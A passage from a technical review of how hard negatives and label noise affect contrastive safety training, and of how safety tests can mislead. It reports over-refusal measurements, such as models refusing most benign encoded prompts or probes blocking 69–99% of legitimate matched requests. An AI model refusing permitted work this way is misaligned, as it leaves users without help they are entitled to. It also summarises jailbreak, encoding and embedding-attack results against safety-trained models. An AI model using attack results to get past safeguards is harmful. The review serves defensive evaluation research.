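where e is the error rate in the whole collection, r is the fraction of the errors that mining picks up, and k is the fraction of examples that the developer keeps. Here that is 0.03 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 0.30. If the developer kept only the hardest 200 and 100 errors were among them, half of the set would be wrong. The share can also grow during training. Correctly labelled hard examples become easier as the model learns, while wrongly labelled ones stay hard unless the model memorises them.

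The damage from a wrong label depends on the loss. The triplet loss has the same slope for every triplet inside the margin, so a wrong label counts about as much as a right one. DCR's Circle loss concentrates on the hardest pairs, so a single mislabelled prompt could dominate an update. In losses that use a frozen copy of the model, the effect also depends on which way the label is wrong. If a benign question is labelled harmful, training pushes it away from its old position, and the model may lose its normal answer. Training keeps a harmful exchange in place if it is labelled benign, which preserves the behaviour that training should remove.

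Retrieval researchers have measured how common false negatives are. For each question, *NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) took the most similar passages that nobody had marked as relevant and used a language model to check them. The model rated 38.8% as relevant in one collection and 47% in another. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 56% of MS MARCO training examples have at least one false negative, although the counts in its table imply 67%. The figure for a collection of scientific papers is about 3%. The share of individual negatives that are false is much lower in MS MARCO, because each example has about 25 mined negatives and most of the affected examples in the study had only one or two false ones.

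These rates do not carry over to safety data. MS MARCO's annotators read only a few passages per query, so most relevant passages have no label. A safety dataset usually has a label for every prompt, and its errors come from wrong or disputed judgements.

### The debiased loss

It is possible to correct for false negatives without knowing which examples they are. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, start from the fact that a random draw mixes two groups. Let D be the distribution of all examples, D⁺ the distribution of those that belong with the anchor, and D⁻ the distribution of the rest. If a share π of the data belongs with the anchor, then

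D(x) = π · D⁺(x) + (1 − π) · D⁻(x)

and therefore

D⁻(x) = [ D(x) − π · D⁺(x) ] / (1 − π)

Without labels, nobody can draw from D⁻. But anyone can draw from D, and altered copies of the anchor can stand in for D⁺. InfoNCE needs only one quantity from the true negatives, the average of exp(s/τ), where s is their similarity to the anchor. Let U be this average over random examples and V the average over known positives. The estimate for the true negatives is

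G = max[ (U − π · V) / (1 − π), exp(−1/τ) ]

and with N negatives the loss becomes

L = −log [ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / ( exp(s(a, p)/τ) + N · G ) ]

The term exp(−1/τ) is the lowest value the average can take, since cosine similarity never falls below −1. Without this floor, sampling error could make G negative and the logarithm undefined. The estimate becomes exact as the numbers of random examples and positives grow.

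If π is 0.1, U is 2.0 and V is 5.0, then G is (2.0 − 0.5)/0.9, or about 1.67. The examples that belong with the anchor make up a tenth of the data but contribute a quarter of the average, because they are so similar to the anchor.

Chuang and colleagues found that the correction raised SimCLR's accuracy on STL10 by 4.26 percentage points. It raised another method's accuracy only from 73.6% to 74.6% on a dataset with 100 classes, where a random negative seldom shares the anchor's class. For sentence representations, it improved results on four of six tasks.

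Robinson and colleagues tested whether hard sampling needs this correction by training four versions on STL10, with and without each. The version with both was the most accurate. Hard sampling alone and the correction alone did about equally well, and each beat plain SimCLR. So hard sampling helped even when some of the negatives were false, and helped more when the loss corrected for them. On sentences, however, combining the two caused numerical problems, so they used hard sampling without the correction. Their evidence for the combination therefore doesn't cover language, which is the case closest to safety training.

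The correction also has a gap that matters for mining. Robinson and colleagues use the same π for hard sampling as for random sampling, but a sampler that favours close examples draws more of those that belong with the anchor. Under their sampler, the share becomes

π · Z⁺ / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β · s) over all the data and Z⁺ is the average over the examples that belong with the anchor. If Z⁺ is three times Z, a π of 0.1 corresponds to an actual share of 0.3, and the loss corrects for only a third of the false negatives. A developer can make up for some of this by tuning π.

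A single value of π has another weakness when classes differ in size. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, studied chest X-rays and their reports, where each common finding appears in 10% to 25% of reports and many others are rare. Using one π for every example forced a trade-off between broad tasks, such as detecting pneumonia, and fine-grained tasks, such as finding images of rare conditions. They got better results by estimating π for each example from the probability a language model assigned to the report's text.

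Safety training has labels, so π would be the share of negatives that are labeled wrongly. In the invented collection, π is 3% for a random set and 30% for the mined one. It would also vary by topic, since people agree much more about violence than about financial advice.

### Discarding the closest candidates

Retrieval developers usually take a cruder approach and discard any candidate that looks suspiciously relevant. Moreira and colleagues, the source of the 95% cap in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, compared it with simpler filters by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 728,160 examples and testing it on 15 search tasks. The scores are NDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

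| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (nearest candidates) | 51.4 |
| Skip the ten nearest | 54.7 |
| Discard above a similarity of 0.7 | 55.8 |
| Discard above the positive's similarity minus 0.05 | 59.8 |
| Discard above 95% of the positive's similarity | 60.6 |

A smaller experiment in the same paper also tested random negatives. On a scale from 0 to 1, random negatives scored 0.525, the nearest candidates without a filter scored 0.541, and filtered candidates scored 0.581 in one table and 0.586 in another. Mining the nearest candidates thus added about 0.016, and removing probable false negatives added at least 0.040 more, so much of the apparent benefit of hard negatives in retrieval depends on filtering them first.

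The filter misses many errors. It reduced false negatives by 57% and 50% in the two collections the researchers checked, which implies that about 17% and 24% of the remaining negatives were still relevant passages. Wang and colleagues warn that such filters also risk discarding valuable hard negatives. Thakur and colleagues object that a fixed percentage ignores the variation between examples.

Their alternative is to check the labels with two language models. A cheap model flags possible false negatives, and a more reliable one confirms or rejects each flag. The researchers then compared three ways of handling the confirmed false negatives, using average NDCG@10 over 16 search tasks.

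| Treatment of false negatives | E5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Drop the whole training example | 0.506 | not tested |
| Drop only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

Dropping the false negatives made little difference, while relabelling them gave the best score for both models, plausibly because a mislabelled passage near the boundary makes an unusually informative positive. The same may hold in safety training, where a benign prompt wrongly labelled harmful becomes a near-miss safe example once corrected.

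A similarity cap would probably work badly for safety data. In retrieval, a passage that is closer to the query than the marked answer is quite likely to be relevant, so closeness is evidence that its negative label is wrong. Near-miss safe examples are close to harmful requests by definition, because they share the same topic and wording. A cap strict enough to catch mislabelled prompts would also remove safe ones, such as questions about how fire investigators recognise accelerants. Checking and relabelling looks more promising, but it only works if each prompt has a correct label.

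### Near misses without a settled label

Many dual-use requests have no single correct label. Whether a question about lock mechanisms or drug doses is harmful depends on the developer's policy and on who is asking. The same example in a shared dataset can therefore be a true negative under one developer's policy and a false negative under another's.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate, from 0 to 100, the harmfulness of 150 prompts chosen to be mostly borderline. Disagreement was greatest at middle to high levels of harm. One prompt that divided people asked which tools the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Some of the variation was systematic, with people who had encountered more toxicity online giving higher ratings on average and more educated people giving lower ones. The level of disagreement in this set is a poor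 guide to ordinary safety data, but it is more relevant to hard negatives, because mining also selects borderline examples.

Automated judges, which label much of the data in this field, disagree in a similar pattern. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models label requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. Of 300 requests for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions about people, one judge labeled 13% safe and another 81%, and the share labeled dual-use ranged from 14% to 59%. Of 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, no judge labeled more than 8% safe, but the share labeled dual-use still ranged from 6% to 35%.

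Raw agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are when most of them are the same. Two judges who each answer "safe" at random 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of prompts. Researchers therefore also report chance-corrected measures such as κ (kappa) and α (alpha), which are 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave one judge the same answers about regulated fields in six languages, its safety verdicts matched 98.8% of the time, but α was only 0.29 because the judge called nearly everything safe.

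The table gives some recent measurements. They cover different tasks, so the rows do not rank the judges.

| Study | Who labelled what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Two people and one model, safety of 1,050 exchanges | All three agree on 90.3%, κ = 0.72 |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | Five models, three yes-or-no questions about each answer | Pairs agree on 89.1%, κ = 0.76 |
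| *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* | One model with three wordings of its instructions, type of response in 2.46 million outputs | All three agree on 75.1%, κ = 0.75 |

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), rewording the instructions given to the same judge model changed the labels of about a quarter of the outputs. The labels describe behaviour, such as complying or refusing. Agreement was only 48.3% for safe redirection, where a model steers a risky request toward something harmless.

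*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that handle sound and video, compared the majority vote of five model judges with that of three people on whether 500 answers were harmful. The two votes differed in 39 cases. The cause was borderline severity in 24 cases, dependence on cultural context in 10, and plain error by the model judges in five. A better judge could have avoided those five errors, but the other 34 cases had no clearly right answer.

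Voting has the same limit. If 90% of qualified reviewers would call a prompt harmful, a majority vote of three independent reviewers labels it harmful 97% of the time, so voting removes most individual mistakes. If only 55% would, the vote labels it harmful 57% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. The two-of-three classifier vote in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* has this weakness on prompts where classifiers can reasonably disagree.

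A prompt's label may also be wrong for the complete exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the two kinds of label, using 6,000 prompts and seven models. Just over half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509 drew an unsafe answer from any model, and 18 drew one from all seven. Most mismatches between the two labels were safe answers to malicious prompts. A developer who trained on exchanges but labelled them by their prompts would therefore put many good refusals in the harmful class.

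A contrastive loss with two classes forces every prompt into one of them. When informed people disagree about a prompt's label, a developer could leave the prompt out, reduce its weight in the loss, or give it a separate position, as CRAFT does with its "rethink" group. Each option loses some of the training pressure that makes near misses valuable. No safety training experiment has yet measured how much these disputed prompts affect robustness or over-refusal.

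### A semi-hard rule for implicit hate

Hate speech research is one of the few areas that test negative selection on contestable labels. Implicit hate works through insinuation, so a hateful post and a harmless one about the same group may share most of their words. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, argue that earlier contrastive methods push apart too many similar posts, which creates false negatives. They instead pick one negative for each post, the closest post with the opposite label that satisfies *FaceNet*'s semi-hard rule. This rule excludes posts closer than the positive, which are the most likely to have the wrong label.

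The main method, ImpSH, uses as the positive for a hateful post a written statement of what the post implies. A variant, AugSH, instead uses a copy of the post with some words replaced by synonyms. The comparison includes ImpCon, which uses the implied statements but contrasts each post with the rest of the batch, and SharedCon, which pairs posts that have the same label and similar meanings. The scores are macro-F1, an average over the hateful and harmless classes, on a dataset the model did not train on. Each score is a mean over four runs.

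| Encoder, training data → test data | Classification only | ImpCon | SharedCon | AugSH | ImpSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IHC → SBIC | 56.9 | 60.8 | 65.2 | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| BERT, IHC → DynaHate | 53.3 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| HateBERT, IHC → SBIC | 58.8 | 63.9 | 63.5 | 58.2 | 65.0 |
| HateBERT, IHC → DynaHate | 54.8 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| BERT, SBIC → IHC | 59.7 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
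| BERT, SBIC → DynaHate | 60.3 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| HateBERT, SBIC → IHC | 59.0 | 60.1 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| HateBERT, SBIC → DynaHate | 60.2 | 60.4 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 60.4 |

ImpSH was best or tied for best in five of the eight settings, but on new posts from its own training dataset, it was best in only one of four settings.

The positives seem to matter more than the negatives. With the same mining rule, replacing the synonym copies with implied statements adds 3.1 points on average. Moving from ImpCon to ImpSH, which changes both the negatives and the loss, adds about 0.8. Semi-hard mining with synonym copies beats plain classification by only about 0.5. However, the batches held just eight posts, so there were few negatives to choose from, and selecting negatives might have a bigger effect with larger batches.

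These results do not show whether the semi-hard rule reduced the harm from wrong labels, because Muhamad and Sari did not measure label errors. They warn that concentrating on borderline pairs can amplify annotation noise and misleading cues such as group names.

### Near misses written by a model

Generated near misses can damage a retrieval model, even though the instruction appears to avoid the labelling problem by fixing their labels in advance. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*. They asked a language model for passages that look relevant to a query but do not answer it, and compared these with passages mined by keyword matching. Generation can still supply examples that no collection contains.

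They took 2,000 queries and grouped all the passages by their representations. About 24% of the generated negatives fell into clusters that contained nothing else, while no other type of text formed clusters of its own. The passages in these isolated clusters tended to have six defects:

- Their content was too general, which was 25 percentage points more common than among the other generated passages.
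- They drifted to another topic.
- They contained text unrelated to the query.
- They avoided the central information that the query asked for.
- They gave background where a better negative would state a specific wrong fact, such as the wrong person or date.
- They were only moderately specific and often followed a template.

Even adequate passages carry traces of the model that wrote them, so good writing alone would not solve the problem. A retriever can learn to recognise those traces without learning anything about relevance. The weight of each generated negative in the InfoNCE loss, relative to a mined one, fell from 1.34 at the start of training to less than 0.005 late in training.

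Zhang and colleagues argue that the generated negatives still affected training. They report that the gradients from these passages stayed as large as those from mined ones, or larger, but pointed in a less useful direction. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse in weight, since in InfoNCE a negative's gradient is its weight multiplied by the slope of its similarity. They may have measured the gradients before applying the weight. The retrieval scores, which average NDCG@10 over four benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100, are clearer evidence of harm.

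| Negatives for each query | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15 random | 62.8 |
| 15 mined | 64.7 |
| Generated only, ordinary instructions | 1.7 |
| Generated only, improved instructions | 11.5 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated, ordinary instructions | 63.1 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated, full remedy | 66.6 |

Adding three ordinary generated passages to the 15 mined ones wiped out most of the advantage that mining had over random selection.

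In the remedy, CausalNeg, the language model first lists the requirements that a relevant passage meets, then writes a passage that breaks exactly one of them. For a question about what an enzyme did in a 2019 study, it might substitute a related enzyme, describe the enzyme's structure instead of its function, or move the events to 2017. It also receives real passages as examples of style. These changes cut the share of generated negatives in isolated clusters from 24% to 3%.

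The other part is an extra loss term,

L = −H + (P − g)²

P is the share of the total weight that the generated negatives receive, and g is their share by number, which is 3/18 here. H is the entropy of the weights among the generated negatives, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. The term adjusts only the representations of the generated passages. As written, H is highest when these passages all have the same similarity to the query, although Zhang and colleagues intend it to give them a range of similarities. The balance term, which keeps generated passages about as close to the query as mined ones, may therefore account for most of the effect.

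Both parts helped on the one benchmark where the researchers removed each in turn. The score was 56.8 with mined negatives alone, 57.1 with only the extra loss term, 57.6 with only the improved passages and 59.0 with both.

Safety training relies heavily on model-written text, including the OR-Bench prompts in X-Boundary and the benign counterparts in *HaloGuard 1.0*. If one language model writes the near-miss safe examples and people or a different model write the harmful ones, the trained model can learn to separate them by style instead of harm. It would then appear to recognize harm in tests from the same source but fail elsewhere. X-Boundary's added data reduced over-refusal most on OR-Bench, which is consistent with learning style, but learning to recognize one type of harmless prompt that looks harmful would produce the same pattern.

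A developer could adapt the retrieval remedy to write safer pairs by having one model write both the harmful and the benign version of a request. The model would keep the topic, length and format the same and change only the feature that determines the label under the policy, such as the target of an action or the amount of operational detail. The developer could then repeat the cluster check on the finished prompts before training, treating clusters that contain only generated prompts of one class as a warning sign.

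Language models may still refuse to write the harmful half. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for variations on violent requests, it refused several times, and they wrote the variations by hand. The instruction also does not settle the label. Li and colleagues had a language model write prompts at 11 requested levels of harm, from fully benign to unambiguously harmful. Across the 150 prompts they selected, the rank correlation between the requested level and people's ratings was 0.59. This is a clear relationship, but people still rated many prompts as more or less harmful than the model was told to make them.

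## Can current tests show the effect of negative selection?

If a developer trains one model on chosen near misses and another on random examples, both could score almost perfectly on a test of plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, because neither needs near misses to tell bomb-making instructions from a soup recipe. The developer might conclude that selection makes no difference, even though the test could not have detected one. The recent evidence for this problem comes mostly from harm detectors rather than contrastively trained models, so it helps identify what tests can miss but doesn't measure how much selection helps.

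### Easy and hard contrasts across languages

Balani and Panda trained classifiers, called probes, on English prompts and tested them on translations of the prompts into nine languages. One probe was trained on an easy contrast between harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and ordinary instructions. The other was trained on a hard contrast between the unsafe half of XSTest and its safe look-alikes. Each contrast had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The table gives the AUROC for English and five of the other languages.

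| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, easy | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The paper says the easy scores on Qwen are above 0.98 in every language, but this is not true of Amharic. On the hard contrast, the 95% confidence interval for Amharic runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may be no better than chance. A researcher who ran only the easy test would conclude that the model represents harm in Amharic almost as well as in English. The probe's training data also included the English original of each translated prompt, which should have made the transfer easier.

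Poor translation could explain part of the drop. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal scores, yet AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 and 0.019 in the other two. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. But the measure compares strings of characters, so it may miss the loss of the one word that makes a prompt safe. The harmful prompts also differ between the two contrasts, so the drop does not come from the choice of negatives alone.

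Easy contrasts can contain clues unrelated to harm. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, but almost none of the ordinary instructions did. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark scored above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed these marks before running the paper's tests.

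### When XSTest is the easy contrast

The same safe prompts can be hard negatives for one set of harmful prompts and easy negatives for another. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using AdvBench and ordinary instructions. The probes separated new AdvBench requests from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.996. On 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic in a similar form, their AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860.

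The false alarm rates differ even more. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in a separate sample. At that threshold, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts but 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs. A developer who checked for over-blocking only with XSTest would have found almost none.

One likely reason is that Röttger and colleagues wrote all of XSTest's prompts as questions, whereas AdvBench consists of instructions. The vocabulary also differs. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.976 at telling AdvBench from XSTest, but 0.535 on the matched pairs. Balani and Panda avoided this mismatch by taking both halves of their hard contrast from XSTest.

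The probes still ranked the harmful request above its legitimate partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. Probes can do this and still raise so many false alarms because a single threshold has to work across topics. Suppose a harmful request about arson scores 0.9 and its legitimate partner 0.7, while a harmful request about fraud scores 0.5 and its partner 0.3. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the fraud request also blocks the legitimate request about arson.

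When Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs, the AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models he tried. This suggests that the easy training contrast limited the original probes, rather than a lack of information in the activations. The result fits the view that the choice of negatives matters, but the probes are small classifiers, and training them leaves the language model unchanged.

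### AUROC and detection at a low false-alarm rate

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would block far too many harmless requests. A deployed filter uses a single threshold, so its developer needs to know how many harmful prompts it catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Take 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Suppose 92 of the benign prompts score below every harmful one, and the other eight score above 70 of the harmful prompts and below the remaining 30. The AUROC is

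0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.944

Keeping false alarms at 1% requires a threshold above seven of the eight awkward benign prompts. That threshold misses the 70 harmful prompts that score below them, so it detects only 30% of harmful prompts. If better training moved those eight benign prompts below all the harmful ones, detection would rise from 30% to 100%, but AUROC would rise only from 0.944 to 1. An improvement limited to near misses can therefore look small in AUROC.

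ShieldGemma-9B, an open safety filter, behaves much like this example. Llorente-Saguer measured an AUROC of 0.939 and a detection rate of 30.4% at a 1% false alarm rate. He also tested two other open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The table shows ranges across three sources of harmful prompts, with detection again measured at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Filter | AUROC, ordinary instructions | Detection, ordinary instructions | AUROC, XSTest | Detection, XSTest |
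|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.988–0.997 | 80–95% | 0.762–0.856 | 15–31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.992–0.998 | 94–99% | 0.983–0.995 | 87–93% |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.7–100% | 0.999 | 98–99% |

Judged by AUROC on ordinary instructions, the three filters are almost interchangeable. XSTest reveals a large difference between them.

The mix of benign prompts also determines the overall score. If a share w of the benign prompts are near misses, then

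AUROC = (1 − w) · A_easy + w · A_hard

where A_easy and A_hard are the scores against each kind of benign prompt. Llorente-Saguer's test had 500 ordinary instructions and 250 XSTest prompts, so w is one third. Averaged over his harmful prompts, ShieldGemma's A_easy is 0.994 and its A_hard is 0.830, which gives the reported 0.939. With near misses at 10% of the benign prompts, the same filter would score about 0.98.

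Detection at 1% false alarms has its own weakness, because very few benign prompts set the threshold. These are the seven or eight highest-scoring prompts out of 750, or only the top two or three if XSTest's 250 are used alone. ShieldGemma's low figures on XSTest are therefore imprecise, but its gap to the other filters is too wide for that imprecision to explain.

### How a model that refuses everything passes

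Many attack tests contain no benign prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines tests in which the attacker disguises a request by encoding it. Such tests usually report how often the model refuses the encoded harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues also encoded benign requests on similar themes in the same way, by replacing letters with similar-looking characters. They sent 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts to four models.

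| Model | Plain harmful refused | Plain benign refused | Encoded harmful refused | Encoded benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for benign ones. Under encoding, Llama is the safest model by the usual measure, the refusal rate for harmful prompts, but it refuses benign prompts equally often, so its harm gap is 0 points. Qwen's harm gap is 61 points, although its refusal rate for harmful prompts is only eight points lower than Llama's. Mistral's refusals of harmful prompts rise from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of benign ones rise even more, from 1% to 63%, so its harm gap shrinks.

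The encoded prompts also come inside a template that states that the text is encoded and instructs the model to work with the encoding. When Zhang and colleagues used the template with unencoded text, Llama refused 83% of benign requests, so most of its refusals were a reaction to the format. The pattern varies with the encoding. For text in a bold mathematical alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of benign ones. A test without benign prompts therefore cannot show whether the model recognised the harm, although a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse encoded text, since few ordinary users send it.

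Testing only harmful prompts can also hide an improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared stages in the training of Tülu 3, whose developers published the intermediate models and included benign look-alikes in the training data. Between the first and last stages, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be due to chance, while refusals of encoded benign requests fell from 79% to 48%. The harm gap, which is the difference between the two refusal rates, grew by 26 points (95% interval 14 to 38).

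Training on only the hardest jailbreaks in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* would also have looked like a clear success if the models had been tested only on attacks, but they refused most harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Testing only on safe prompts is misleading too, because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on XSTest's safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues added the unsafe prompts for this reason.

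### What 41 behaviours can show

In the ablation by Simko and colleagues, the embedding attack succeeded on 2 of 41 behaviours (4.9%) with generated hard examples and on 5 (12.2%) without them. For x successes in n trials, with p = x/n, Wilson's 95% confidence interval is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 1.3% to 16.1% for two successes and 5.3% to 25.5% for five. If the two results are treated as independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in favour of the model without generated examples to 21 points in favour of the model with them.

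Because both models faced the same behaviours, a paired test is more sensitive. It counts only the behaviours on which one model failed and the other did not. If there are k of these and all favour the same model, the two-sided p-value is

2 · (1/2)ᵏ

For k = 5 this is 0.06, and for k = 6 it is 0.03. The model without generated examples failed on only five behaviours, so the test was too small to show a significant improvement at the usual 5% level, even for a model that resisted every attack. Attacking each behaviour with six settings doesn't solve this, because attempts on the same behaviour are not independent.

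A researcher would need about 230 behaviours per model to detect a true difference between 12.2% and 4.9% four times out of five, if the two sets of results were independent. About 110 would be enough if both models faced the same behaviours and every disagreement favoured the better one. The full triplet model without generated examples resisted REINFORCE-GCG on all 80 behaviours, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 4.5% for the attack.

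### Testing on the near misses used in training

A model can also score well on a test by learning the habits of whoever wrote the near misses, a skill that does not carry over. In research on matching images with captions, for example, hard negatives had been made by swapping or replacing words in true captions, which often produced nonsense such as "the grass is eating the horse". Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *SugarCrepe* that text-only models beat the best image-matching models on nine of ten existing tests without using the image, by choosing the caption that was more plausible or more grammatical.

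Hsieh and colleagues then built a test with fluent, plausible false captions and balanced it so that these clues no longer helped. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that included swapped-word negatives. The negatives raised accuracy from 68.8% to 94.5% on the old kind of swapped captions, but only from 70.8% to 76.2% on the new kind. About four fifths of the apparent gain disappeared, even though both tests swapped parts of a caption. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, add that such gains often come with losses in a model's other abilities.

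Safety tests can overlap with training data. DCR used XSTest's safe prompts for training. The overlap is less direct for WildGuard. *WildGuard* (2024) reports using GPT-4 to write benign training prompts modelled on XSTest's ten categories. This may explain some of WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 on XSTest, although WildGuard also leads slightly on ordinary instructions.

Using different prompts from the same source may not be enough either. Schwarz had language models write the candidates for his matched pairs and checked each pair by hand. Text-only classifiers trained on some of the pairs still reached an AUROC of 0.865 to 0.955 on others. On the main set of 70 pairs, adding the model's activations did not measurably improve performance. The matched pairs therefore still contain clues in the wording, and a probe trained on them may have learned those clues.

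### What a fair comparison would report

A fair comparison needs a control set of the same size, drawn at random from the same pool. Testing the bottleneck claim also requires a second loss. Suppose attack success is 20% with an old loss and random examples, 12% with the old loss and hard examples, 8% with a new loss and random examples, and 6% with the new loss and hard examples. In this invented case, selection lowers attack success by 8 points under the old loss but only 2 under the new one, an average of 5. Changing the loss lowers it by an average of 9 points. The loss would therefore matter more than selection, and a study that used only the old loss would have overstated the effect of selection.

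The comparison should report attack success at equal over-refusal rates, just as detectors are compared at a fixed false-alarm rate. Language models have no simple threshold to adjust, so matching over-refusal rates requires training with several proportions of benign look-alikes. The benign test prompts should include every format that the attacks use. Some of the look-alikes in the test should come from writers or models that did not supply the training data. Each source should have a separate score, because an average depends on the share of prompts from each source.

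Researchers should publish attack results for each behaviour so that others can run paired tests. They should also use more than one attack setting, because the ranking of defences can reverse between settings. In the embedding attacks by Simko and colleagues, one setting succeeded 20% of the time against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded 2% of the time against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. Fixed sets of attacks also overstate robustness to attackers who adapt to the defence.

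Researchers should use more than one judge and check each one on answers to plain benign prompts. The jailbreak judge that Zhang and colleagues tried labeled 61% to 70% of such answers as successful attacks, so they reported only refusal rates.

More test prompts cannot make up for having only one training run per method, because randomness in training affects all of a model's answers. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if every run of one method beat every run of the other, a two-sided permutation test would give p = 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs per method, there are 70 ways to divide the results, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70 ≈ 0.03.

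Training each combination of two losses and two ways of selecting examples four times would produce 16 models. At 12 hours each, the most that Simko and colleagues needed for Llama 3 8B, training would take 192 GPU-hours. REINFORCE-GCG takes about two GPU-hours per behaviour, so attacking 230 behaviours on all 16 models would take 7,360 GPU-hours. Testing would therefore use most of the compute, and most of it would have to be done with an attack that needs less.
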